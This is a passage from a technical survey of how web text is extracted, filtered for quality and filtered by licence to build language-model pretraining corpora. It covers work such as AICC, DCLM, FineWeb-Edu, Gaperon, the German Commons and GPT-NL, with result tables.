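The same reasoning applies to register, the style of language that suits a situation. Forum posts tend to be informal and come with usernames and dates, while encyclopaedia entries are formal and divided into headed sections. Layout can also correlate with reliability if websites that check their facts share design habits that careless ones lack. A model could then learn the shortcut of treating claims under tidy headings as more credible, even though anyone can format a false claim that way.

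Researchers need to measure how strongly layout predicts topic or reliability across the web, because page categories do not show this. Bournonville and colleagues' annotators agreed on the genre of 97.1% of pages after a second round, but their genres are themselves types of layout. For example, a page made to sell things counts as a "list" if it consists mainly of a product grid.

An extractor can weaken these correlations by removing footers and menus, but it can also create new ones. If it drops the replies from forum pages but leaves articles intact, a question without an answer becomes a sign that the text came from a forum. Line breaks and lists usually remain in some form, so removing boilerplate doesn't remove all layout information.

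### AICC: one crawl, two extractors

To test how much extraction affects the trained model, Ma and colleagues built two corpora from the same two Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the text of the first, AICC, with their own tool, MinerU-HTML, and the text of the second with Trafilatura. MinerU-HTML uses a small language model to label each block of a page as main content or not, then converts the main content to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and code with symbols. The researchers then filtered both corpora and removed duplicates in the same way.

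AICC documents were 1.16 times as long on average. After filtering, AICC contained 372 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 317 billion for the other corpus. MinerU-HTML also preserved structure much better. On a separate set of 545 test pages, its code blocks had a similarity of 0.91 to the originals (1 is identical), compared with 0.13 for Trafilatura, which often removed the indentation. For formulas, the scores were 0.94 and 0.61.

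The researchers also had a language model compare 10,000 pairs of documents. After adjusting for how common each difference in length was, they estimated that it would choose the AICC version 72% of the time. However, it tended to choose the longer version, which won 75–98% of comparisons when it came from AICC and 51–92% when it came from Trafilatura, depending on the difference in length. The overall result may therefore partly reflect a bias toward longer text.

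Finally, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 62 billion tokens from each corpus and tested both on 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | AICC | Trafilatura corpus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 47.54% | 45.61% |
| Reasoning | 59.83% | 59.34% |
| Reading comprehension | 42.37% | 42.02% |
| All 13 | 50.82% | 49.74% |

The overall gain of 1.08 points is small enough that it could be due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated the training of a similar-sized model three times, its score on another set of benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with Resiliparse text and 1.0 with Trafilatura text. Ma and colleagues tested their models at 15 stages of training, and the AICC model was ahead at 14 of them. This is mildly reassuring, but the results are not independent because they all come from the same two training runs.

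Yu and colleagues found that the choice of extractor mattered less for larger models. They compared Resiliparse, Trafilatura, jusText and a model-based extractor similar to MinerU-HTML. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of models trained on the extracted text differed by up to 0.019 at 400 million parameters, but by no more than 0.003 at 1.4 billion. The AICC experiment used different pages and benchmarks, so the two results can both be right. Together, though, they make it hard to predict how the choice of extractor would affect the average score of a much larger model.

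Averages can hide large effects on particular skills. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which 20% of the text came from pages with data tables. On questions about tables, the models scored 11.9% when the text was extracted with Resiliparse, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. jusText generally deletes tables, and Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of their cells, so missing information probably explains much of the gap.

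Neither experiment isolates the effect of formatting. The extractors changed both the words in the training text and their layout, and a model trained on more complete pages may just have learned more facts. The results show that extraction affects what a model learns, but not that the model learns to use layout as a shortcut.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Website templates repeat phrasing as well as layout. If every page of a travel site says "X is a town in Y", the grammar of that sentence becomes a sign of geography. Shaib and colleagues studied this kind of regularity. They call a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb, a syntactic template. A template t is spuriously predictive in a domain d (a subject area) when

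P(t | d) is much larger than P(t),

that is, when it is much more common in that domain than in the dataset as a whole.

To control the correlation, the researchers built a synthetic training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each example links two entities, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each type of relation had its own syntactic template with deliberately vague wording. For countries, one sentence read "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The researchers trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on the set and tested whether they could supply the second entity.

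The experiments tested each fact with the template from its own domain and with one from another domain. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrased the sentence with a different structure. In each table cell, the first score is for the template from the fact's own domain and the second is for the template from another domain.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
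|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Changing the template cut the score to roughly half of what it was with the original wording, and the largest model was no more resistant than the smallest. Substituting antonyms made almost no difference within a domain, even though it reversed the meaning of the sentence. One model correctly completed a sentence about Ontario with "Toronto" but answered "the Ottawa River" when the sentence had a template from another domain.

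The vague wording limits how far these results apply to ordinary questions. "Has a fundamental association with" doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country, a capital or a river. In training, the template was one of the few clues to which relation the researchers meant, so it was sensible for models to rely on it. The experiment shows that models can learn the association and that it can outweigh a reversal of meaning, but not how often they rely on grammar instead when the words make the question clear.

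Shaib and colleagues therefore also devised a test for models that have already been trained. The tester takes prompt templates from a known training set, here FlanV2, a collection of tasks with standard phrasings, and tries each input with every template. Templates that produce a correct answer count as in-domain for that input, and the rest as cross-domain. The tester then rewords the prompts in the same four ways and compares the two groups. A model that relies on syntax should do well in-domain even when the words no longer make sense, and much worse cross-domain.

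With synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's score on classifying the sentiment of short messages fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Part of this gap probably comes from the sorting. If a prompt worked in its original wording, a near-copy will probably work too, so any model sensitive to phrasing would show some difference. Antonyms also lowered OLMo-2-7B's in-domain score, to 0.46, so its answers on this task did depend on meaning. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2.

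Associations of this kind can also make a model's refusals of harmful requests less dependable.

### From a regularity in the corpus to a model's behaviour

A formatting artifact matters only if a model learns it during pretraining and then responds to it in use. There is some evidence for the first step. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) found that a classifier trained to tell web corpora apart could also recognise text generated by models trained on them. But a model may reproduce the style of its corpus without giving worse answers as a result.

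The clearest causal evidence comes from editing the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces the phrase "I hope it is correct", which the model Tülu 3 adds to some mathematics answers, to a subset of the data used in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model how to respond to users. Removing the phrase from the data also removed it from the answers. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), edits to the training text changed which opening word, placed after a paragraph break, improved a model's mathematics score. Small regularities can therefore affect performance as well as style. Both experiments changed particular words, however, and Shaib and colleagues trained their OLMo-2 models on a small, uniform dataset after ordinary pretraining. In a web corpus, pages with any one layout are mixed with billions of pages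 that have other layouts.

In Li and colleagues' work on tables, a model trained on text extracted with Resiliparse outperformed the models trained on Trafilatura and jusText text in every table format tested, including the Markdown that Trafilatura produces. Resiliparse separates table cells with spaces, so the result is a reason for caution about assuming that a model becomes dependent on its extractor's format.

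A direct test would keep the words of a corpus fixed and change only the layout. One model would train on pages with their original line breaks and lists, and another on the same pages with these layouts shuffled between topics and between reliable and unreliable sites. If only the first model changed its answers when a question or claim appeared in a different layout, the cause would be the correlation of layout with topic or reliability in its training data. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the effect shrinks with scale, as the differences between extractors did in Yu and colleagues' experiments, or persists, as the reliance on syntax did in OLMo-2.

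## Filtering web text for quality

Pipelines usually discard most of the text they extract. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied the filters of DCLM, a widely used web corpus, to a sample of Common Crawl. Simple rules, such as requiring English text without too much repetition, left 13% of the sample. Removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%.

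Filtering increases the share of pages with features the classifier has learned to score highly, whether or not those features make a page worth training on.

### Training a quality classifier

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the standard method:

1. Choose a small collection of documents to serve as good examples.
2. Take the same number of random web pages to serve as bad examples.
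3. Convert each document into a list of numbers that reflects its words or meaning.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Score every page in the crawl and keep the top share, for instance the best 10%.

Every page from the chosen collection is labeled good and every page from the random sample is labeled bad, regardless of how well it is written, because nobody judges the pages individually. As in the COVID-19 X-ray datasets, the label records where an example came from, so the classifier can use any difference between the two sources, including topic, length, tone and layout.

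Suppose that 40% of the good examples begin by defining their subject, compared with 4% of random web pages. With equal numbers of both, 40 / (40 + 4) = 91% of the documents with such an opening are good examples. The classifier will learn to reward the opening, even on a page whose definition is wrong. In general, the score of an ideal classifier for a document x is

s(x) = G(x) / (G(x) + W(x)),

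where G(x) is the probability of drawing x from the good examples and W(x) the probability of drawing it from the web. Accuracy and usefulness affect the score only if they differ between the two sources.

### Three sets of good examples

| Pipeline | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pages linked from Reddit, Wikipedia articles, books | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
| DCLM | OpenHermes 2.5 answers, popular ELI5 posts | Pages from the web corpus RefinedWeb |
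| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages that a language model rated highly | Web pages that it rated lower |

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI chose texts that people had already selected by editing them, publishing them or recommending them on Reddit. It also randomly kept some pages that scored low on similarity to these texts, so that the corpus would include pages unlike them.

The examples of good text used to train DCLM's classifier resemble a chatbot's answers. *GneissWeb* (2025), a corpus that reuses the classifier, describes them as a combination of OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, and high-scoring posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Language models wrote most of OpenHermes, so the classifier can also score text higher for features typical of machine writing.

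FineWeb-Edu uses model ratings instead of a reference collection. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. Pages that score at least 3 stay in the corpus. Because the good and bad examples come from the same crawl, their source no longer predicts the label, but the ratings depend on the instructions given to Llama. Under these instructions, pages are judged on whether they would help with teaching "from primary school to grade school". They earn points for coherence, a consistent writing style and resemblance to a textbook, and only pages without complex content can get the top score.

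In *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 10,000 Arabic web pages twice, once with FineWeb-Edu's instructions in English and once with the same instructions translated into Arabic. The model tended to give the pages lower scores when the instructions were in Arabic.

The choice of good examples affects which pages a filter keeps. According to *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), FineWeb-Edu's filter favours sites such as Britannica and phys.org, while DCLM's favours question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, and the DCLM model did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning. A model trained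 on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM scored close to the better of the two on most of these tests.

Much of a filter's effect comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. *Organize the Web* (2025) tested this by sampling pages at random in the same topic and format proportions that each filter produces. This reproduced the effect of FineWeb-Edu's filter better than that of DCLM's. Both filters still led to higher benchmark scores than the random samples did, so they also select pages within each category that improve those scores.

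Evidence is mixed on whether DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's filter works better in languages other than English. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that a French classifier trained on DCLM's examples improved results, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu's did no better than using no classifier. The paper suggests that educational value may be harder for a small classifier to learn. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapted both filters to many languages and found only modest differences between them.

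### When an extractor stands for low quality

A filter can also learn traces of earlier processing. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained three classifiers for Arabic text, each on different good and bad examples. The bad examples came from Common Crawl's ready-made WET text for two of the classifiers, and from pages extracted with Resiliparse for the third.

To test them, people labelled 50 WET pages and 50 pages extracted with Trafilatura as good or poor. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply the following counts:

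| Classifier | Good examples | Bad examples | Good Trafilatura pages kept | Poor Trafilatura pages kept | Poor WET pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wikipedia | WET, without duplicates | 2 of 23 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 47 |
| B | Wikipedia and two other collections | WET | 9 of 23 | 1 of 27 | 1 of 47 |
| C | Wikipedia and FineWeb2 | Resiliparse | 22 of 23 | 3 of 27 | 22 of 47 |

Classifier A rejected nearly everything, including 21 of the 23 good Trafilatura pages. Its only training examples of good text were Wikipedia articles, so it probably learned to tell an encyclopaedia from the rest of the web. Classifier C was also trained on good examples from FineWeb2, a corpus of ordinary web pages in many languages, and it matched human judgments much more often on Trafilatura text. But it kept almost half of the poor WET pages.

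One possible reason is that C learned to recognise extractors. Many of its good examples came from FineWeb2, which was extracted with Trafilatura, while all its bad examples were extracted with Resiliparse. C could have learned to penalise traces of Resiliparse, which a poor WET page lacks. The test cannot confirm this, because it used only 100 pages and the good examples also differed from the bad ones in topic and style.

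AlOtaibi and colleagues left Resiliparse text out of the test because it was C's class of bad examples, and including it could have made C look better than it was. This was a reasonable precaution, but the test therefore didn't measure how C scores good pages extracted with Resiliparse. Extracting the same pages with both tools and comparing C's scores would show this. The risk was smaller in their own pipeline because they applied C only to Trafilatura text.

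### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Changing a page's style while keeping its content tests more directly what a classifier rewards. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did this with 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the corpus that FineWeb-Edu was filtered from. They told a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, keeping all the facts, adding none and staying within 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two Nvidia classifiers trained on other language models' ratings.

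| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Poor pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of rewritten pages that reached the usual threshold of 3 although the original scored 2 or less. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose least, but its classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages at a stricter threshold of 4. Average scores are a poor guide here because a filter acts only on pages near or above its threshold.

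One of the pages was a customer's account of a cup of chocolate tea. Adding a heading and rewriting it in the third person raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, just short of the threshold, but made it no more useful to a school. The score of a short post with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson plan on binary code already scored 4.17, and its score hardly changed.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and the rewritten versions had higher average scores than the originals in every area. Average scores also differed greatly between areas, with science near the top, so a fixed threshold favours some subjects over others.

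Part of the increase comes from the rating instructions, which reward organised and coherent writing. Rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, or changed more than their style. In the lesson plan, for example, the language model added a closing sentence recommending the resource to teachers. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of Wikipedia's formatting from that of other improvements, but it shows that the score can rise a great deal without new information.

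Three people rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, to test whether the error came from the small classifier or from the ratings it was trained on. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that the language model's ratings were already too high. But the researchers had chosen the pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

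### Benchmark questions among web pages

A filter that favours question-and-answer text may also favour benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to evaluate language models. Copies of benchmark questions end up on the web. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions among 99,965 FineWeb pages to see how highly different classifiers would rank them.

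Fifteen questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, ten from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ten from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each became a separate document with its answer choices and solution. The researchers then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers:

- DCLM's classifier placed all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%.
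- FineWeb-Edu's also ranked these questions high, but lower and less consistently than DCLM's.
- An older textbook classifier, which had filtered the training data of the language model OLMo 1, favoured benchmark questions less than DCLM's did.
- Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them. It had learned from ratings of general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar.

The training examples may explain this. A benchmark item has a short question, a direct answer and sometimes brief reasoning, much like an ELI5 post or an OpenHermes answer. FineWeb-Edu's instructions mention exercises with solutions, which is also the format of a mathematics benchmark.

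A filter changes how common a type of document is by a factor of

(share of that type kept) / (share of all documents kept).

If the filter keeps all the leaked questions but only 5% of all documents, the factor is 1 / 0.05 = 20. In the experiment, the 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions made up 0.025% of the documents before filtering and would make up 0.5% of the top 5,000. A model trained on a fixed amount of text would then train on each leaked question about 20 times as often, even though the filter creates no new copies. A looser filter limits the effect, since keeping half of all documents can at most double the share of any type.

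The researchers inserted the questions used in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many such questions are on the web. To estimate that, Godey and colleagues searched for the wording of MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of OLMo. They found 1% of the questions in OLMo 1's data and 24% in OLMo 2's data, which includes DCLM. The two datasets differ in other ways, and some matches were generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

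OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its training data than on the rest. But Mistral-7B, from another developer, also scored 5.4 points higher on the same questions. They may simply be easier, or they may be so widespread that they entered other companies' training data too. Either way, a quality filter can raise a benchmark score partly by keeping text that contains the answers, which makes it harder to judge filters by benchmarks.

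### Dialect, code and minority languages

Filters can also discard writing by particular groups. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, such as omitting "is" in "he at home". *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic dialect detector to measure how much AAL remained in 12 pretraining corpora.

| Corpus | Documents flagged as AAL |
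|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without its word blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is the most informative, because FineWeb-Edu was selected from FineWeb. The share of flagged documents is about 33 times lower in FineWeb-Edu. C4's blocklist of offensive words removed about 37% of the flagged documents but only about 8% of all documents.

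Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality on web texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to texts flagged as AAL than to texts in what the researchers call White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using an encyclopaedia this way doesn't always put a dialect at a disadvantage.

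The detector makes these results uncertain. Speakers of AAL checked texts that it had flagged in C4 and found features of the dialect in only 23–45% of them. The share was smallest where the detector was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to remove. The flagged texts in the filter test were also shorter on average, which may have affected their scores. A second experiment used transcripts of conversations, song lyrics and social media posts that were more reliably AAL. The transcripts scored higher than the lyrics and posts on most filters, but the experiment included no matching texts in mainstream English, so it cannot show how large the disadvantage is.

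General filters may also undervalue programming code. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared DCLM's classifier with a method that selects pages as different from one another as possible. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens chosen by each method.

| Selection of web pages | General tasks, accuracy | Code, bits per byte |
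|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.66% | 2.73 |
| DCLM's classifier | 50.21% | 2.67 |
| Most varied pages | 48.91% | 2.56 |

Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. DCLM's classifier gave the best results on general tasks. On code, it beat random selection but did much worse than the varied selection. The ranking on code stayed the same when 30% of the training text came from a dedicated code collection. The classifier probably removes many pages with code, although the scores alone cannot show which pages it removed. Comparing the pages it kept with those it removed, a method for auditing pretraining corpora, would show this more directly.

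A filter can penalise text of a kind that is rare in the corpus even if it uses no examples of good text. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PRIOR-BASED NOISY TEXT DATA FILTERING*, propose removing documents whose words are unusually rare or common in the corpus. When they added Chinese text amounting to 1% of an English corpus, the method treated nearly all of it as noise. They defend this by arguing that a model could not learn Chinese from so little text. The same Chinese documents would be worth keeping in a corpus with more Chinese, so their "quality" depends on what else the developers collected.

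### Why filtering raises benchmark scores

Despite these problems, filters usually improve a model when the amount of training is fixed. In the comparison above, DCLM's classifier added 2.55 points on general tasks. The Arabic gains were smaller. AlOtaibi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 34.03% without a quality classifier, 34.29% with classifier C and 34.70% with an educational classifier modelled on FineWeb-Edu's. When they trained three models on samples of the final corpus, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, so the gain from classifier C could easily be chance.

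Developers often assume that filters help by finding text similar to the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models and five sets of good examples. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally rose as they kept a smaller share of the web text. However, when the good examples were mathematical web pages, a very strict filter lowered accuracy, perhaps because it selected text that was too specialised.

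If stricter filtering had made the text more like the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. For every set except ARC-Easy, four of the five, they improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of the sets, a strict filter left the model worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on unfiltered text.

Ranking pages by their score s(x) is the same as ranking them by the ratio G(x) / W(x), so a page scores highly if it is much more common among the good examples than on the web. Suppose that discussion posts make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked science exercises make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The discussion posts have a ratio of 2 and a score of 0.67, and the exercises have a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. A strict filter keeps the exercises and drops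 the discussion posts, even though the posts are ten times as common among the good examples.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters work mainly by removing text typical of the unfiltered web, much of which is poor. To test whether training on the good examples themselves would work as well as filtering, they used a classifier to select the top 20% of a web corpus as a new, very large set of good examples. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then trained a second classifier to separate the set from the web and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the result scored 53.8%. Both models had the same amount of training, and neither had to repeat any text.

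This shows that the good examples are not necessarily the best text to train on, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of removing noise from the effect of preferring exam-like text. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into ten groups by score, the highest-scoring groups were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. They accept that classifier-based filtering should be seen only as a way to align training with the evaluations.

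The researchers also looked for a sign of quality that doesn't depend on a benchmark. When they deliberately scrambled documents, models trained on cleaner text often predicted the scrambled text better than models trained on the scrambled text itself. Text selected by a quality classifier showed no such pattern. They suggest that the classifier measures something closer to similarity in style or subject than to quality.

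Gaperon's results also suggest that benchmark scores and writing quality can diverge. Its developers selected text for linguistic quality without favoring educational content. The resulting models did worse than comparable models on benchmarks, but a language model judge tended to rate their writing higher. The models also differed in their training methods, so the filter may not be the only reason.

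### When unfiltered text wins

Filtering also leaves less text to train on, a drawback that these comparisons mostly leave out. Mohri and colleagues asked which version of a dataset produces the best model when there is no limit on model size or training time. They made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, from one that only removed repetitive pages to one that used the full DCLM pipeline. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the text repeatedly.

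At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text performed worse than most of the others, however long it trained. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text eventually outperformed those trained on all five filtered versions. The researchers tested how well the models predicted text from three other collections, including FineWeb-Edu, so unfiltered pages helped even with the kind of text that a quality classifier prefers.

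The small sample puts the strictest filter at a disadvantage. Keeping 2.1% of 670 million tokens leaves about 14 million, which training has to repeat many times. A company filtering all of Common Crawl has far more text left and may not need to repeat it as often. The experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues are closer to this case because they always left enough text to avoid repetition, so their results and those of Mohri and colleagues can both be right.

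To estimate what would happen at full scale, Mohri and colleagues varied the size of the sample. With 670 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters did better on unfiltered text than on filtered text after about one pass through the unfiltered text. It needed three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's full pool, they predict that unfiltered text would give better results at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. The forecast covers only the simple rules of RefinedWeb, not a quality classifier, and it could be far off because it extends a trend from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion.

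Researchers also deliberately added junk text to the training data. Documents with shuffled words harmed small models, but models with 330 million parameters eventually benefited from moderate amounts. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Random strings of letters contain no such information, but larger models mostly learned to ignore them.

Mohri and colleagues expect more harm from false statements that look like good text. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and used a language model to judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones, though most pages did neither. If false but well-written pages are the main danger, a quality classifier offers limited protection, because it may score them highly for their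 style even though their claims are false.

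## Filtering by licence and by opt-out signals

Besides filtering pages for quality, a pipeline may filter them by whether their use is permitted. An opt-in rule keeps only text that has an open licence or no copyright, while an opt-out rule keeps everything except text from sites that have objected. Either rule can change the content of a corpus as well as its size, because people who grant permission tend to publish different things from those who refuse it.

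### Who publishes under open licences

Copyright restricts the copying of most original writing. An open licence lets anyone copy a work, sometimes with conditions. Creative Commons, a widely used family of licences, includes CC BY, which requires reusers to credit the author, and CC BY-SA ("share-alike"), which also requires them to release adaptations under the same licence. Other Creative Commons licences prohibit commercial use or adaptation, and open corpora usually exclude text released under them. Text in the public domain, such as work whose copyright has expired, has no such restrictions.

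A pipeline can look for permission or refusal in several places:

- a licence link or tag in a page's HTML
- the metadata that a library or dataset supplies with each document
- a list of websites that permit reuse
- a site's robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which pages they should not fetch

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) explains why some kinds of text are common in an open corpus. Writing by US federal employees is in the public domain. Open-access mandates lead scientists to license their papers openly, wikis have a tradition of open licensing, and the free-software movement encourages programmers to share code. Most commercial publishers have no comparable reason to let others republish their work.

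The Common Pile, a corpus of 1,838 gigabytes after filtering, reflects these differences. US patents make up 36% of it, while its dedicated news collection, drawn from 20 outlets including Global Voices, Meduza and Tasnim News Agency, makes up less than 0.02%. Kandpal and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance when they trained models. They cut patents to 4% of the training text and repeated the news collection six times, but that collection still supplied only 0.04%.

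Openly licensed research papers are also unevenly distributed across fields. In one collection of about 6.3 million, 39% belong at least partly to medicine and 0.6% to history. Medicine is a large field regardless of licensing, so measuring the effect of licensing would require the same figures for all papers, open or not.

### The German Commons

Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, combined openly licensed German text from 41 sources, mostly libraries, courts, parliaments and Wikimedia projects. They relied on the providers' licence metadata without auditing it, and tried to limit errors by using established institutions. Their counts, in billions of tokens, show how closely licence and subject go together:

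| Domain | Public domain | Attribution | Share-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 72.66 | – | 0.01 |
| Cultural, mostly books | 49.83 | 3.54 | 0.64 |
| Web | 0.10 | 30.60 | 4.15 |
| Political | 0.84 | 0.03 | 2.68 |
| Legal | 2.78 | 0.20 | – |
| Scientific | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Economic | 0.11 | – | – |
| Total | 126.61 | 34.48 | 7.93 |

(The totals add up to 169 billion tokens, although Gienapp and colleagues give the size of the corpus as 154.56 billion. Nearly all the surplus is in the web row, so those figures are less reliable.)

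News accounts for 43% of all tokens in the table, but for 57% of the public-domain tokens and none of those under attribution licences. Web text accounts for 21% of all tokens and 89% of those under attribution licences. The probability that a token comes from a particular domain therefore depends heavily on its licence.

As a result, a small change in the list of accepted licences can remove much of the text on a particular subject. Excluding share-alike text would remove only 5% of all tokens, but 75% of the political text, 53% of the scientific text and all of Wikipedia. The lost political text would be mainly European Union documents and the minutes of the historical Reichstag, while documents of today's federal parliament would stay. Accepting only public-domain text would leave a corpus that was 97% news and books.

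The news is also old. The largest source covers nearly 2,000 newspapers published between 1671 and 1994, and the only source of current news is Wikinews, with about 10 million tokens. Most of the historical text comes from scanned pages, and the software that reads them tends to misread German umlauts. News reporting in this corpus is therefore correlated with dated language and scanning errors, which are artifacts of what libraries were free to digitise and share. A language model could learn to associate these artifacts with news in general. Gienapp and colleagues analysed the text but did not train a model on it, so they did not observe this effect.

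Longer documents also tend to be older. Cultural texts, mostly old books, supply 84% of the tokens in documents longer than 32,768 tokens. A developer who used the longest documents to teach a model to handle long inputs would train it largely on historical literature.

### Finding a licence on a web page

Ordinary web pages have no catalogue record of their licence. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for finding a page's licence, which they used to collect text for the Dutch language model GPT-NL. Earlier tools searched a page's code for Creative Commons addresses. The newer tool parses the HTML and looks for licences in the page's metadata and links. It records where it found each licence and whether several contradict one another. A metadata tag counts as stronger evidence than a link in the main text, which might belong to an article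 about licensing or to the credit for a single photograph.

Even a licence in the footer may not cover the website's text. The GPT-NL team gives the example of a notice that the site's icons are under CC BY, which the tool would detect as an open licence.

To avoid such false positives, the team added three checks:

1. They grouped pages by domain and removed domains without a suitable licence.
2. They kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually applies to the whole site.
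3. They sorted the remaining domains by size, checked those with more than 250,000 words by hand, and kept only the ones whose licence they could confirm.

The icon notice could pass the first two checks because it names an acceptable licence and appears in the footer. Someone has to read it to notice the mistake.

These checks left 37 million words. By the team's token counts, that is about 0.04 billion of the 2.76 billion Dutch tokens the tool had found, although part of the loss came from removing Wikipedia and duplicates. The checks also favour large sites with one policy for everything they publish. A small website fails the third check however clear its licence, and a site whose authors license each article separately may fail the second.

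Web pages make up only about 0.1% of the 36.4 billion Dutch tokens in the finished corpus, while municipal council documents make up 39%. The corpus also includes more than 750,000 court rulings, many with the same section titles and similar wording at the beginning and end of sections. Like website templates, these repeated elements make a text's form a strong clue to its subject.

The team excluded share-alike text, including Wikipedia, because a court might treat a language model as an adaptation of its training data, in which case the model would have to carry the same licence. As a substitute, they used scripts to turn facts from Wikidata, a public-domain database, into Dutch sentences, and had a language model rephrase them. The rephrasing made the sentences less repetitive, but they were still worse than human writing. The licence rule thus changed the style of the corpus's encyclopaedic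 text.

### Stricter and looser checks

| Corpus | Evidence used for web pages | Check by hand | Share-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | Licence tags and links, with their position | Domains with over 250,000 words | Excluded |
| Common Pile | Search for Creative Commons markers | 1,000 largest domains | Included |
| MixtureVitae | Lists of sites, licence keywords | Selection of sites for the lists | Included |

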